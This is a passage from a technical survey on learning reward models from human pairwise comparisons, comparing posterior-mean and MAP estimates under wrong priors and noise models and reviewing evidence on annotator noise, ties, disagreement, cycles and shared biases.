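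Sáenz and Sur checked the formula by sampling from a posterior with 1,000 observations, 1,000 weights and a wrong prior, and the samples closely matched the predicted distribution. They also compared the posterior mean with maximum likelihood when the true weights are +1 or −1 and the prior is a standard normal. The posterior mean had a much lower squared error at every plotted ratio where a finite maximum likelihood fit exists. Its squared error was also lower after they rescaled both estimates to remove their bias.

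This is a mild test of a wrong prior because the assumed variance is correct and only the shape is wrong. Maximum likelihood is also a weak competitor, and the test does not compare the posterior mean with an estimator that uses a tuned penalty.

### Learning the prior from the data

The standard Bayesian reply to a bad prior is empirical Bayes, which estimates the prior from the data and then computes the posterior as usual. For a Gaussian prior of unknown variance τ², the classic procedure chooses the τ that maximises

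Z(τ) = ∫ p(w | τ) exp(−L(w)) dw,

the probability that the prior and the noise model together assign to the observed choices. If τ is too small, the prior makes consistent choices improbable. If τ is too large, the prior spreads its probability over many datasets that people did not produce.

Computing Z(τ) requires another integral over d dimensions, which *Parametric Mean-Field empirical Bayes in high-dimensional linear regression* (2026) describes as extremely difficult to compute by standard numerical integration or sampling. Many researchers therefore replace the posterior with a mean-field approximation, a simpler distribution that treats the weights as independent. Mukherjee, Sen and Sen (2023) prove in *A Mean Field Approach to Empirical Bayes Estimation in High-dimensional Linear Regression* that this approach can recover an unknown prior under certain conditions on the features.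 But Sáenz and Sur point out that the simplest mean-field approximations fail in their setting, where n and d are comparable.

Fan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Bayes linear regression in high dimensions*, avoid the integral by estimating the moments of the prior directly. Let X be the matrix of feature differences, y the vector of numerical ratings and ν² the variance of the rating noise. If the prior has mean zero, their estimate of its variance is

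τ̂² = (‖Xᵀy‖² − ν²‖X‖²) / ‖XᵀX‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The formula subtracts the part of ‖Xᵀy‖² that noise alone would produce and attributes the rest to the weights. The expected squared error of the estimate falls in proportion to 1/min(n, d), whatever the ratio of n to d. The width of the prior is therefore easy to learn even when α is far below 1.

The full shape of the prior is much harder to learn. The method estimates higher moments in order, using the lower ones to correct each new one. Fan and colleagues prove that it recovers the whole prior if n grows almost as fast as d, and that no method can succeed with substantially less data. But the guaranteed accuracy improves extremely slowly, because it depends on how many moments the method uses, and in the theorem this number grows no faster than √(log N / log log N), where N is the smaller of n and d. When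 N is one million, this expression is only about 2.3. The method may do better in practice.

These results also concern numerical ratings with a known noise variance, and weights drawn independently from a single prior. For binary choices, *Empirical Bayes inference in sparse high-dimensional generalized linear models* (Tang and Martin, 2023) gives guarantees for a prior that depends on the data, but assumes that most weights are zero.

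For a Gaussian prior, these limits matter little because only the width has to be learned. In the rating example with α = 2, empirical Bayes would bring the posterior mean's error close to 0.41, the same as that of the tuned penalised fit. The two approaches can still differ when the noise model is wrong, because empirical Bayes relies on that model to choose the width, while held-out tuning can use any measure of performance.

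### Where both estimates end up under a wrong noise model

With d fixed and n large, the average log loss L(w)/n approaches its expected value, which is the unavoidable randomness of people's choices plus the average KL divergence from their actual choice probabilities to the model's. Let w̃ be the weights that minimise this divergence. If the expected log loss at another w is higher by δ, the posterior density at w relative to w̃ falls roughly like exp(−nδ). With δ = 0.01 and n = 2,000, this factor is about two in a billion. The prior contributes only a factor that does not change with n, so the posterior concentrates around w̃, and its mean and mode both approach w̃.

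Robert Berk proved a result of this kind in 1966, and Bas Kleijn and Aad van der Vaart extended it to much more general models in 2006. So with enough comparisons per parameter, the posterior mean and the MAP estimate have the same bias, and averaging over the posterior can't remove it.

The harm depends on the kind of error. Suppose the chance that a person chooses A depends only on the true reward difference w·x, but through a function other than σ. If the features are independent Gaussian variables of equal variance, w̃ still points in the same direction as w. The part of x at right angles to w is independent of the choice, so giving it weight only adds noise to the predictions, which raises the expected loss because the log loss is convex. The resulting reward ranks answers correctly, although w̃ has the wrong length.

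Now suppose people also favour longer answers, choosing A with probability σ(w·x + b·ℓ), where ℓ is the difference in length. If length is one of the features, the fit converges to the true weights plus an extra b on length. This model fits the choices perfectly but overvalues length, and more comparisons only make the learner more confident in it.

The KL-closest weights need not be the best ones for ranking. *Gibbs posterior for variable selection in high-dimensional classification and data mining* (2008) notes that a wrong logistic model can converge to weights that classify worse than other weights in the same model. This can happen because log loss penalises confident mistakes heavily, so minimising it may increase the number of errors while making a few of them less severe. The paper instead uses a Gibbs posterior, which replaces the log-likelihood with the loss the user cares about.

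When α is moderate, the posterior does not collapse and the two estimates can still differ. *Matching prior pairs connecting Maximum A Posteriori estimation and posterior expectation* (2023) compares the posterior mean with a ridge-penalised logistic fit, which is the MAP estimate under the same Gaussian prior. It reports a gap whether or not the logistic model is correct. In both cases, replacing the ridge penalty with one derived from a specially matched prior brings the MAP estimate closer to the posterior mean.

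Averaging over the posterior may be more valuable for predicting choices than for estimating rewards. The posterior predictive distribution is a mixture, so it can differ from every distribution that a single set of parameters produces. *An improper estimator with optimal excess risk in misspecified density estimation* (2019) gives an example from density estimation, where the posterior can fail to concentrate near the best parameter while the averaged prediction keeps its worst-case guarantee. But a reward model has to provide a score, and a good averaged prediction does not guarantee a good average score.

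### A posterior that overfits

In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014; shorter journal version 2017), Grünwald and van Ommen give an example in which this difference is severe. For each data point, they toss a coin. On heads, x is uniform between −1 and 1 and y is Gaussian noise with mean zero. On tails, x and y are both zero. The learner averages over polynomials of degree 0 to 50 and assumes the noise has the same variance everywhere.

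The best model is the simplest, a flat line at zero. It is closest to the truth in KL divergence and has the lowest squared error, and the prior gives it substantial weight. Yet with 100 data points, the posterior mean curve overfits badly, and as the number of points grows, the posterior moves to increasingly complex polynomials. The roughly 50 points at zero lie exactly on the correct line, but they violate the assumption of constant noise. If the learner deletes them, the ordinary posterior performs very well.

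The failure occurs because mixtures are more flexible than single models. Many different curves can pass near the easy points and spread out elsewhere, so their average prediction is narrow at zero and wide away from it. No single polynomial with constant noise can reproduce this pattern, so the mixture gets a better log loss than the best single model. The posterior puts more weight on the complex curves that produce this pattern, even though their average is a poor estimate of the flat line.

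Grünwald and van Ommen found the same behaviour with independent Gaussian features instead of polynomials. In a single ridge regression with many parameters, the posterior eventually concentrated on the right answer, but it needed far more data than a correct model would. This doesn't contradict the convergence theorems, which need much stronger conditions when the model is wrong and don't establish how much data is enough.

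Their remedy is to raise the likelihood to a power η below one:

p_η(w | data) ∝ p(w) · exp(−η L(w)).

A smaller η gives the data less influence relative to the prior. The SafeBayes algorithm chooses η by predicting each data point from the earlier ones. It averages the losses of individual draws from the posterior, so a mixture that fits better than its members does not score better. In the polynomial example, it chose η ≈ 0.4, and the overfitting disappeared. When the model was correct, SafeBayes did almost as well as the ordinary posterior.

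For a MAP estimate with a squared penalty, this remedy is equivalent to changing the penalty's strength, so anyone who tunes the penalty can already apply it. Minimising η L(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖² gives the same weights as minimising L(w) + (λ/(2η))‖w‖². For example, η = 0.4 is equivalent to a penalty 2.5 times as strong.

The tuning criterion matters, though. In ridge regression with a fixed noise variance, SafeBayes closely resembled cross-validation on squared error, but cross-validation on log loss did not work. Empirical Bayes gave a penalty that was far too weak. Cross-validation also had serious problems in some of the wider experiments, so tuning on held-out data is not fully reliable.

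It is unclear how far this applies to reward models. The Bradley–Terry model has no separate noise variance that easy points could distort, and Grünwald and van Ommen say more study is needed to tell whether similar failures occur in real data. Grünwald and John Langford had already proved that Bayesian inference can fail in this way in classification, which is closer to pairwise choice, but their example was much more artificial.

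### Cold posteriors

Experiments with neural networks often point in the opposite direction. In 2020, Florian Wenzel and colleagues reported that Bayesian neural networks predicted better when they sharpened the posterior to

p_T(w | data) ∝ [p(w) exp(−L(w))]^(1/T), with T below 1.

The cold posterior effect occurs when a posterior with temperature T below 1 predicts better than the ordinary posterior. The tempered posterior has the same form as the Gibbs distribution in the replica calculation, so T = 1 gives the ordinary posterior and T near zero leaves only the mode. If the best T is very small, something close to a point estimate does better than the Bayesian average.

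Barbier and colleagues report that in a linear model with Gaussian ratings and a Gaussian prior, the error of the posterior mean is the same at every temperature. They attribute this to features that are alike in every direction, but it holds for any features, because cooling raises the posterior density to a power, which changes a Gaussian's width but not its centre. Cooling only the likelihood does change the estimate, because it weakens the prior relative to the data.

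Laurence Aitchison attributed the effect to how people build image datasets. Curators often keep an image only if several annotators agree on its label. If S annotators must agree and each chooses the label with probability p, they all choose it with probability p^S, but the ordinary likelihood includes only p. Raising the likelihood to the power S, which is above one, corrects this.

Suppose the same filter is applied to comparisons, so that three people independently follow the Bradley–Terry model and a curator keeps only unanimous pairs. Among the kept pairs, the odds of A over B are e^(3δ), where δ is the true reward difference, so the labels follow σ(3δ). With δ = 1, a single person chooses A 73 percent of the time, but 95 percent of the unanimous verdicts favour A. A reward model fitted to the kept pairs ranks answers correctly, but its weights are three times too large for predicting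 individual people. Cooling would not shrink these weights, though it can still improve the score on a test set that went through the same filter, because larger weights are correct there.

The right power depends on how the noise model is wrong. Curated labels favour a power above one because they are less noisy than the model assumes, while Grünwald and van Ommen's noisy points have more noise than the fitted variance allows, which favours a power below one.

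Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026) review the dispute over other proposed causes in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*. One group traced most of the effect in its experiments to data augmentation, which adds altered copies of training images, but another found that the effect could persist when the Bayesian model accounted for augmentation properly. Heavy-tailed priors reduced the effect in one study that used careful sampling.

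Cheng and colleagues then tested seven approximate inference methods and four families of priors on three image datasets, without augmentation, at temperatures from 1 down to one ten-millionth. The results depended heavily on the inference method and little on the prior family. The cold posterior effect was strong for mean-field methods, mixed for a Gaussian approximation around the mode, and weak for methods that train several networks and push their weights apart. The methods with several networks often matched or beat ordinary training even at T = 1.

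These results suggest that much of the effect in practice comes from poor approximations to the posterior. They don't rule out the prior as a cause, because the experiments kept the priors' settings, including their width, fixed. The tuning budget was also small. Still, when a point estimate beats a supposedly Bayesian network, the reason may be the approximation rather than the posterior mean itself.

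*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) adds that a wrong model produces the effect only if the ordinary posterior underfits. It also shows that a cold posterior is the ordinary posterior for a different prior and likelihood, so tuning T changes the model, much as tuning a penalty changes the prior.

The effect also appears outside image classification. In *Priors Matter* (2025), Bayesian agents that learn the long-term value of their actions did better at lower temperatures in a set of small arcade games. The paper cites a proof that, under certain conditions, temperature does not affect predictions with large samples, but a reinforcement learning agent starts with very little data.

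### Bias that the comparisons cannot reveal

Some errors in the noise model cannot be detected from the data. Suppose that on certain prompts people choose answer A over answer B 60 percent of the time. A may be better, with people slightly more likely than not to recognise it, or B may be better, with people systematically misled. Both explanations predict the same choices, so no number of comparisons can distinguish them. If A is better in the first case by as much as B is better in the second, any policy must, in at least one case, lose at least half of the value that depends on choosing correctly on those prompts.

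*Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) states a different lower bound for this kind of feedback, but the proof is wrong. The bound shrinks exponentially as comparisons accumulate, which would allow a learner to overcome the bias with enough data. The proof assumes that the two cases produce different labels, but under the paper's definitions the labels are the same. The proposed remedy, a signal that identifies the affected prompts, also fails because the majority verdict on those prompts is the same in both cases. The learner would need to know the direction of the bias or have other evidence about which answers are better.

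A learner who considers both cases equally likely gets a posterior mean reward difference of zero on these prompts. RLHF with that reward would not push the language model toward either answer. The posterior has two equally high peaks, so the MAP estimate would be an arbitrary choice between them, and RLHF would then train the language model toward an answer that has an even chance of being the worse one. The posterior mean has this advantage only if the learner's model of human comparisons allows for people being misled. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model does not, so its posterior mean and mode both favour A.

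## What human comparison data show about the noise model

A learner who uses the Bradley–Terry model assumes that all annotators share one reward function and that each choice departs from it by independent noise of a known kind. Real choices break these assumptions in several ways, some of which change only the size of the fitted rewards, while others can reverse the order of the answers.

### How often people agree

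Two people who compare the same two answers agree about three times in four. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, reports 72.6 percent agreement among the labelers who produced the training data and 77.3 percent among a separate group.

Newer datasets give similar figures. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. On average, two experts agreed on 71.4 percent of the pairs, and all three agreed on 57.8 percent. They agreed more about law than about the arts. In *TaP* (2025), which describes a way to generate preference data automatically, human annotators agreed on nearly 80 percent of 300 sampled pairs.

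Independent Bradley–Terry noise could produce such agreement rates. If reward differences are normally distributed with variance 5, as in several examples above, two independent annotators agree on about 72 percent of pairs. But annotators who never make mistakes could also agree that often, if 17 percent of them firmly prefer the less popular answer on every pair.

Asking the same person twice helps to separate these explanations. If noise causes all the disagreement, people should agree with their own earlier choices no more often than with other people's, whereas if taste causes all of it, they should always repeat their choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68.0 percent of them. This shows that people's choices contain a lot of noise. It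 can't show how much disagreement is due to taste, because sampling error alone is about 11 points either way and the questions differ from those in the other datasets.

The participants repeated 73.9 percent of the choices they had first rated "much better" and 58.6 percent of those they had rated "slightly better". The Bradley–Terry model predicts a difference in this direction, because larger reward differences produce more consistent choices, but the sample is too small to establish that the difference is real.

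### Random mistakes

Suppose answer A's reward is 3 higher than answer B's, and annotators click the wrong button 10 percent of the time. Without these slips, they would choose A with probability 0.953. With them, the probability is 0.9 × 0.953 + 0.1 × 0.047 = 0.862. A model that ignores the slips gives this probability when the reward difference is 1.83, so its posterior mean and MAP estimate both converge to 1.83 instead of 3.

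| True difference | Share choosing A without slips | Share choosing A with slips | Fitted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 68.5% | 0.78 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 86.2% | 1.83 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 89.8% | 2.18 |

The better answer in each pair still wins more often than not, so the ranking is unchanged. However, the reward differences implied by the pairs no longer add up. If A's true reward is 3 above B's and B's is 3 above C's, the comparisons imply leads of 1.83 for A over B, 1.83 for B over C, and 2.18 for A over C. No set of three rewards can match all three leads, so the fitted rewards are a compromise.

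A better likelihood solves this problem. If ε is the rate of slips, the probability of choosing A is

P(A preferred to B) = ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(z),

where z is the true reward difference. One pair isn't enough to estimate ε, because a share of 86.2 percent fits a difference of 3 with slips as well as a difference of 1.83 without them. Many pairs can reveal it, since slips prevent even the best answers from winning more than 90 percent of the time.

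Surprising labels also have less influence under this likelihood. When a label contradicts an estimated lead of 3, the slope of the ordinary loss is 0.95, but with ε = 0.1 it is 0.26. However, the likelihood is no longer log-concave, so the posterior can have several peaks, and its mean and mode can be further apart than under the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

### Ties and filtered labels

The Bradley–Terry model has no ties, but people often see no clear winner. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing answers from two anonymous language models, can call a tie or say that both answers are bad. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.8 million Arena votes and counted 35 percent of those between unrelated models as ties.

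Developers can drop ties or count each one as half a win for both answers. The effect of either choice depends on how ties arise. In Davidson's model, which Bakshi and colleagues use, the probabilities of A winning, B winning and a tie are proportional to e^(z/2), e^(−z/2) and a constant ν. Alternatively, people may perceive the reward difference with logistic noise and call a tie when the perceived difference is smaller than some threshold. The table assumes a true lead of 1, ν = 1 and a threshold of 1.

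| Source of ties | A wins / B wins / tie | Fitted lead, ties dropped | Fitted lead, ties as half wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's model | 50.6% / 18.6% / 30.7% | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Threshold | 50.0% / 11.9% / 38.1% | 1.43 | 0.80 |

Under Davidson's model, dropping ties only loses data, but if people use a threshold to decide when to call a tie, dropping ties exaggerates the better option's lead. The estimated order is correct in all four cases. A likelihood that includes ties as a third outcome avoids the exaggeration if it correctly describes how ties arise.

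Filtering out weak preferences works like dropping ties under a threshold. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* began with 821 judgments, including 148 ties. Its reward model used only 291 pairs with a clear preference, because participants had been inconsistent about slight ones. A Bradley–Terry fit to filtered labels tends to exaggerate reward differences, as it did with unanimous votes in the previous section.

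How often people reject both answers also changes over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied about 1.26 million Arena votes between models that did not change. Voters did not know which models they were judging, and for the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend. This is good evidence for using comparisons instead of absolute ratings. But a developer who drops pairs when people call both answers bad will unintentionally apply a stricter filter each month.

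### Sharper choices between similar answers

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of A over C equal the log-odds of A over B plus those of B over C. Bakshi and colleagues tested this on Arena by giving each model one score and multiplying the score difference by a factor k that depends on how closely the two models are related. If the Bradley–Terry model is right, k is 1 for every kind of pair.

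Relative to unrelated models, the estimated k was 1.37 for versions of the same model, 1.26 for different sizes from one generation, and 1.12 for other models from the same company. When k is 1.37, an answer expected to win 70 percent of the time wins 76 percent. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7 percent of its 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, while their results against other models implied 60.3 percent. A smaller set of votes from 2025 showed the same pattern, but with less precise estimates.

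One explanation is that similar answers share most of the qualities that people judge inconsistently, so these cancel in a comparison and leave less noise. Votes did tend to be more decisive when the two answers had more similar wording. Models that differed only in version or size also tied more often, in 43 to 44 percent of votes, so people tend either to see no difference between similar answers or to agree on which is better.

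The plain scores put the odds between related models about 9 percent too close to even. A correction with four to six extra parameters roughly halved that error and predicted held-out votes better, though most of the improvement in predicting votes came from modelling ties. The order of the leaderboard barely changed. Bakshi and colleagues caution that these scores describe whole models averaged over prompts, while a reward model scores individual answers, so their results don't show that reward models have the same problem. Whether they do is worth testing, because developers often collect comparisons between two answers from the same model.

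In the 2024 data, the votes also varied more around the Bradley–Terry predictions than independent choices should, with 1.71 times the expected variance. If correlated votes caused all of the excess, a posterior that treats the votes as independent would have standard deviations about 24 percent too small.

### Choices that track regret

In robotics and games, people often compare short segments of behaviour. The usual model assumes that they prefer the segment with the higher sum of rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead prefer the segment with less regret, meaning the one that falls less far short of the best possible behaviour. When actions have certain outcomes,

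regret = V(start) − (sum of rewards + V(end)),

where V is the total reward that the best policy would collect from that state onward. Suppose each step costs 1 and a vehicle has to reach a goal. Two steps toward the goal and two steps away from it both have a reward sum of −2, but the steps toward the goal have zero regret and the steps away have a regret of 4.

Knox and colleagues taught participants a delivery game, including its rewards as amounts of money, then collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people. They left out answers of "can't tell". The regret model predicted held-out choices with an average log loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for always predicting 50 percent. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 57, 54 and 50 percent for the choice a person made. The improvement is modest, but the regret model led to a nearly optimal policy more often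 when training sets were small. Both models did so when training sets were large.

Under the summed-reward model, comparisons can also fail to show whether reaching the goal is best. If each step has a reward of −1, adding 2 to every step makes it +1, and it becomes best never to reach the goal. The differences in summed reward between segments of equal length stay the same, so the predicted choices don't change. Regret does change, so the regret model can distinguish the two reward functions.

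This matters less for ordinary comparisons of language model answers. If both answers follow the same prompt and end the interaction, the two models make the same predictions. Their predictions can differ when people judge one turn of a longer conversation, where a clarifying question may have little value in itself but lead to a better answer later.

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) adds that people's choices depend on how capable they think the system is. For example, a short route along a cliff looks good to someone who thinks the driver is perfect, but terrible to someone who doesn't. In the paper's study with human participants, changing these beliefs significantly changed preferences. A learner could include such beliefs in the likelihood, but would have to know or estimate them.

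### People who want different things

Stable disagreement between people does more harm than random mistakes. Suppose 40 percent of people prefer A to B by 5, while 60 percent prefer B by 2. The average difference is 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 2 = +0.8, so A has the higher average reward. But the share of comparisons that A wins is

0.4 × σ(5) + 0.6 × σ(−2) = 0.397 + 0.072 = 0.469.

The Bradley–Terry difference for a share of 46.9 percent is −0.12, so the fitted reward is higher for B. This estimate is typically two standard errors below zero with about 1,000 comparisons and about six below with 10,000. The posterior mean and the MAP estimate both converge to −0.12, so more data doesn't improve either estimate.

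The error occurs because a choice contains little information about how strongly a person prefers one option. When the difference is 5, a person already chooses A more than 99 percent of the time, so a difference of 50 would add almost nothing to A's share.

Whether −0.12 is wrong depends on the goal. A developer who wants to follow the majority would be content with B. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) argue for the average reward, because comparisons determine each person's rewards only up to an added constant. These constants shift every answer's average equally, without changing their order, but they can change the order under other rules, such as maximising the reward of the least satisfied person. They acknowledge that the choice is a social and political question.

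With plenty of data and a flexible reward model, the fitted rewards instead rank answers by Borda count, the probability that a random person prefers an answer to a random alternative from the dataset. Shirali and colleagues calculated the average reward and the Borda count for a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated rewards separately for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. The average reward was highest for "not at all likely", but the Borda count was highest for a middling answer that none of the three groups ranked first.

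The Borda count also depends on which alternatives the dataset contains. Changing the mix of alternatives could change the order in 306 of 1,519 Pew survey questions. The proportion may differ for language model answers, and the calculation assumes a particular choice model within each group. But a developer's choice of pairs can still affect the fitted order, even with unlimited data.

### The sign estimator

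*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) proposes minimising the number of choices that the estimated reward ranks in the wrong order, instead of the log loss. Its central assumption is that people's rewards are distributed symmetrically around the average. For any two answers, a difference in reward that is above the average difference by some amount is then as common as one below it by the same amount. Under this assumption, the majority prefers the answer with the higher average reward on every pair.

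On a single pair, a Bradley–Terry fit also follows the majority. The difference appears when one set of weights must fit many pairs. Aouad and colleagues show that if the feature differences are Gaussian, the Bradley–Terry fit points in the same direction as a weighted average of people's weight vectors. Each person's influence is proportional to the average variance of their choices, so people with strong and consistent preferences count for less.

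For example, suppose two features are independent and standard normal, half of the population has weights (5, 1), and the other half has (−3, 1). The average is (1, 1). People in the first group have stronger preferences and therefore get about two thirds as much influence as those in the second. The Bradley–Terry fit converges to about the direction (0.2, 1), which is 33 degrees from the average and ranks 18 percent of pairs wrongly. The weights are distributed symmetrically around their average, so the sign estimator converges to the correct direction.

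The guarantee requires the feature differences to have a continuous distribution that covers a region around zero. Under some further conditions, the angular error falls roughly in proportion to n^(−1/3), so halving it takes about eight times as much data. A correct parametric model usually achieves n^(−1/2), which requires about four times as much. Finding the exact minimum is computationally hard, so Aouad and colleagues replace the sign function with a smooth curve that they make steeper during training.

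The sign estimator was tested on 200 simulated people, each a language model prompted with a real person's survey answers. The average of their fitted weights served as the truth. With 200,000 comparisons, the estimator reduced the angular error from about 63 to 41 degrees, and disagreement with the true average reward from about 13 percent of pairs to less than 8 percent. The simulated people did not satisfy the symmetry assumption, so the method is somewhat robust to violations of it, but the test provides no direct evidence about real annotators. With independent Gaussian features, an error of 63 degrees would mean disagreement on 35 percent of pairs, so the features here were far from independent.

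The sign estimator fails in the example with groups at +5 and −2 because the deviations from the average are not symmetric. They are +4.2 for 40 percent of people and −2.8 for 60 percent. A wins only 46.9 percent of comparisons, so the estimator prefers B, although the average favors A. It also returns only a direction for the weights, so it could not recover the size of the average difference even if it preferred the right option.

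### What information about annotators is needed

No method can always recover the average reward from anonymous comparisons. A population in which everyone has a reward difference of −0.12 would produce the same 46.9 percent as the two groups in the example. Shirali and colleagues prove that the order of the average rewards isn't learnable without some information about annotators. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a related theorem that identifying the types of annotators requires rankings of three or more answers, not just pairwise choices. Such a ranking links several comparisons by the same person, a link that is missing from anonymous single choices.

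A Bayesian could still put a prior on the mixture of people and compute a posterior mean, but even with unlimited anonymous data, the prior would determine the relative probability of the two populations above.

Shirali and colleagues consider how much extra information would help. If each person labels two comparisons, the learner can estimate how much reward differences vary between people. This gives an approximate correction,

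P(A preferred to B) ≈ σ(m) + ½σ″(m)V,

where m is the average difference, V is its variance between people and σ″ is the second derivative of σ. In a simulated environment with three types of people, the correction moved the learned policy closer to the best one. In the example, even with exact values for the probabilities that the method estimates, the equation gives m = 1.33. The sign is right but the size is not. A gradient search that starts at zero would stop at m = −0.66 instead, because the fit there is nearly as good, so this method can't reliably recover the average either.

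A second method collects a label from every type of person and keeps only unanimous results. Among these, the odds in favor of A equal e raised to the sum of the reward differences, because multiplying the individual odds adds the differences. In the example, the learner would collect two labels from the first group and three from the second. The sum is 2 × 5 − 3 × 2 = 4, and dividing by five gives exactly 0.8. But only about one in 590 sets of five labels would be unanimous. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any consistent loss of the kind they study must discard comparisons on which the types disagree.

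The unanimous method was also tested on a Llama model with three simulated types who preferred long, short or medium-length text. Its reward model agreed with the true average on 93.9 percent of test pairs, compared with 89.6 percent for ordinary training.

Fitting a separate reward to each type and averaging the results is more efficient. If the learner knows each person's type, this recovers the rewards of +5 and −2 in the example, and therefore their average of +0.8.

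| Method | Information needed | Result when the true average is +0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, posterior mean or MAP | Anonymous choices | −0.12 |
| Sign estimator | Anonymous choices | Prefers B |
| Approximate correction | Two choices from each person | +1.33 or −0.66 |
| Unanimous choices only | Labels from every type, in proportion | +0.8 |
| Separate rewards, then the average | Each person's type | +0.8 |

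A learner that doesn't know people's types can try to infer them from repeated choices by the same people. Aouad and colleagues tested an algorithm that alternates between assigning people to groups and fitting a reward to each group. It beat ordinary training with two groups but got worse with three or five. The sign estimator beat it in every case.

The choice between the posterior mean and the mode matters more once the learner fits a separate reward for each group, because the average across groups depends on the size of each group's reward difference, not just its sign. If 100 people from the first group compare A and B once each, there is a 51 percent chance that they all choose A. Maximum likelihood then gives an infinite difference for that group, so the average is infinite too. The posterior mean and mode are finite, but they depend on the prior for how strong preferences can be.

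### Cycles

Any reward model gives a consistent order, so if people choose A over B and B over C at least half the time, they should also choose A over C at least half the time. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, notes that researchers have reported violations in psychology and e-sports. Most earlier tests reject this property only when there is evidence against it, so a small dataset can pass because it contains too little information. Toyoda's test instead requires positive evidence that the property holds, but it has so far been applied only to simulated choices.

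Random noise can produce cycles in single choices, so counting cycles is not enough to test the Bradley–Terry model. With three answers whose rewards are 2, 1 and 0, a Bradley–Terry annotator produces a cycle 12.7 percent of the time, and with equal rewards, 25 percent. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers, reports cycles in 4.7 to 15.3 percent of cases for three language models acting as judges. Noise could explain these rates. A better test is to compare how often each cycle occurs in each direction, because the two directions are equally likely under the Bradley–Terry model whatever the rewards.

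A group's majority preferences can also form a cycle when no member's preferences do. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) discusses the classic case of three people with the rankings A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No reward can reproduce these majorities, and a Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same reward. Equal rewards can be correct if they are meant to represent the group's average. For example, if each person's first, second and third choices have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the average reward of every answer is 1.

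If one person's preferences really form a cycle, no reward function describes them. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) drops the single score and models the preference between each pair of answers directly, so there is no longer a choice to make between the posterior mean and mode of the reward.

### Biases that annotators share

Some errors push most annotators in the same direction. For example, annotators may favour longer answers, more formatting, or answers that agree with their opinions. According to Bakshi and colleagues, Chatbot Arena can adjust its scores for length and formatting by adding them to the Bradley–Terry model. But as the previous section explained, comparisons alone can't separate a shared bias from real value, so the information needed to separate them has to come from the prior.

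Suppose the fitted coefficient on length is 1, and a learner splits it into real value and bias, using independent normal priors with equal variance. With unlimited data, the posterior mean and the MAP estimate are both 0.5 for each part. If the prior variance were three times as large for bias as for real value, both estimates of real value would be 0.25.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence of a systematic error in ratings of how harmful prompts are. On a scale from 0 to 100, more inconsistent annotators gave ratings 13.2 points lower on average. The scale could explain part of this difference, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Even so, removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict for 18.6 percent of prompts, which shows that filtering annotators can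 change the conclusions as well as reduce the noise.

Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that some answers reflect no preference. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A noise model can give such answers less weight but cannot extract a preference from them. This example involves ratings, though, and people may find it easier to compare two concrete responses, especially when one is clearly better.

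### Which departures can be repaired

| Departure | What a repair requires |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes | A better likelihood, with a rate of slips |
| Ties and filtered labels | A better likelihood, with ties or the filter included |
| Sharper choices between similar answers | A better likelihood, with noise that depends on similarity |
| Choices that track regret | A better likelihood, with regret in place of summed reward |
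| Stable disagreement between people | Annotators' types, or repeated labels from the same people |
| A shared bias toward length or agreement | Evidence about quality from outside the comparisons |
| Cycles within one person's preferences | A model without a single reward |
| Answers that reflect no preference | Different questions or different annotators |

The posterior mean again has the lowest expected squared error when the likelihood and prior are both correct. Adding annotators' identities can restore this guarantee when people disagree. In the last three rows, neither changing the likelihood alone nor replacing the mode with the mean is enough.

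The ordinary Bradley–Terry model is right when researchers simulate annotators by drawing choices from it. Knox and colleagues did this in 100 random versions of their delivery game, where each preference model learned from choices it had generated. Such experiments test how well a method learns when its assumptions hold, but not whether people satisfy them.

In *TaP*, language models that labeled data agreed with each other more than 90 percent of the time, compared with nearly 80 percent for people. This higher agreement doesn't make the models' remaining errors independent, since they may share the same biases.

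Among human choices, Arena votes between unrelated models fit the Bradley–Terry model most closely. Bakshi and colleagues compared the log-odds of each direct matchup with the log-odds implied by the two models' results against shared opponents. The slope was 0.99, and Bradley–Terry predicts 1. Bradley–Terry therefore describes these comparisons well, at least for averages over many prompts and people.

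## The prior over rewards and the number of comparisons per parameter in practice

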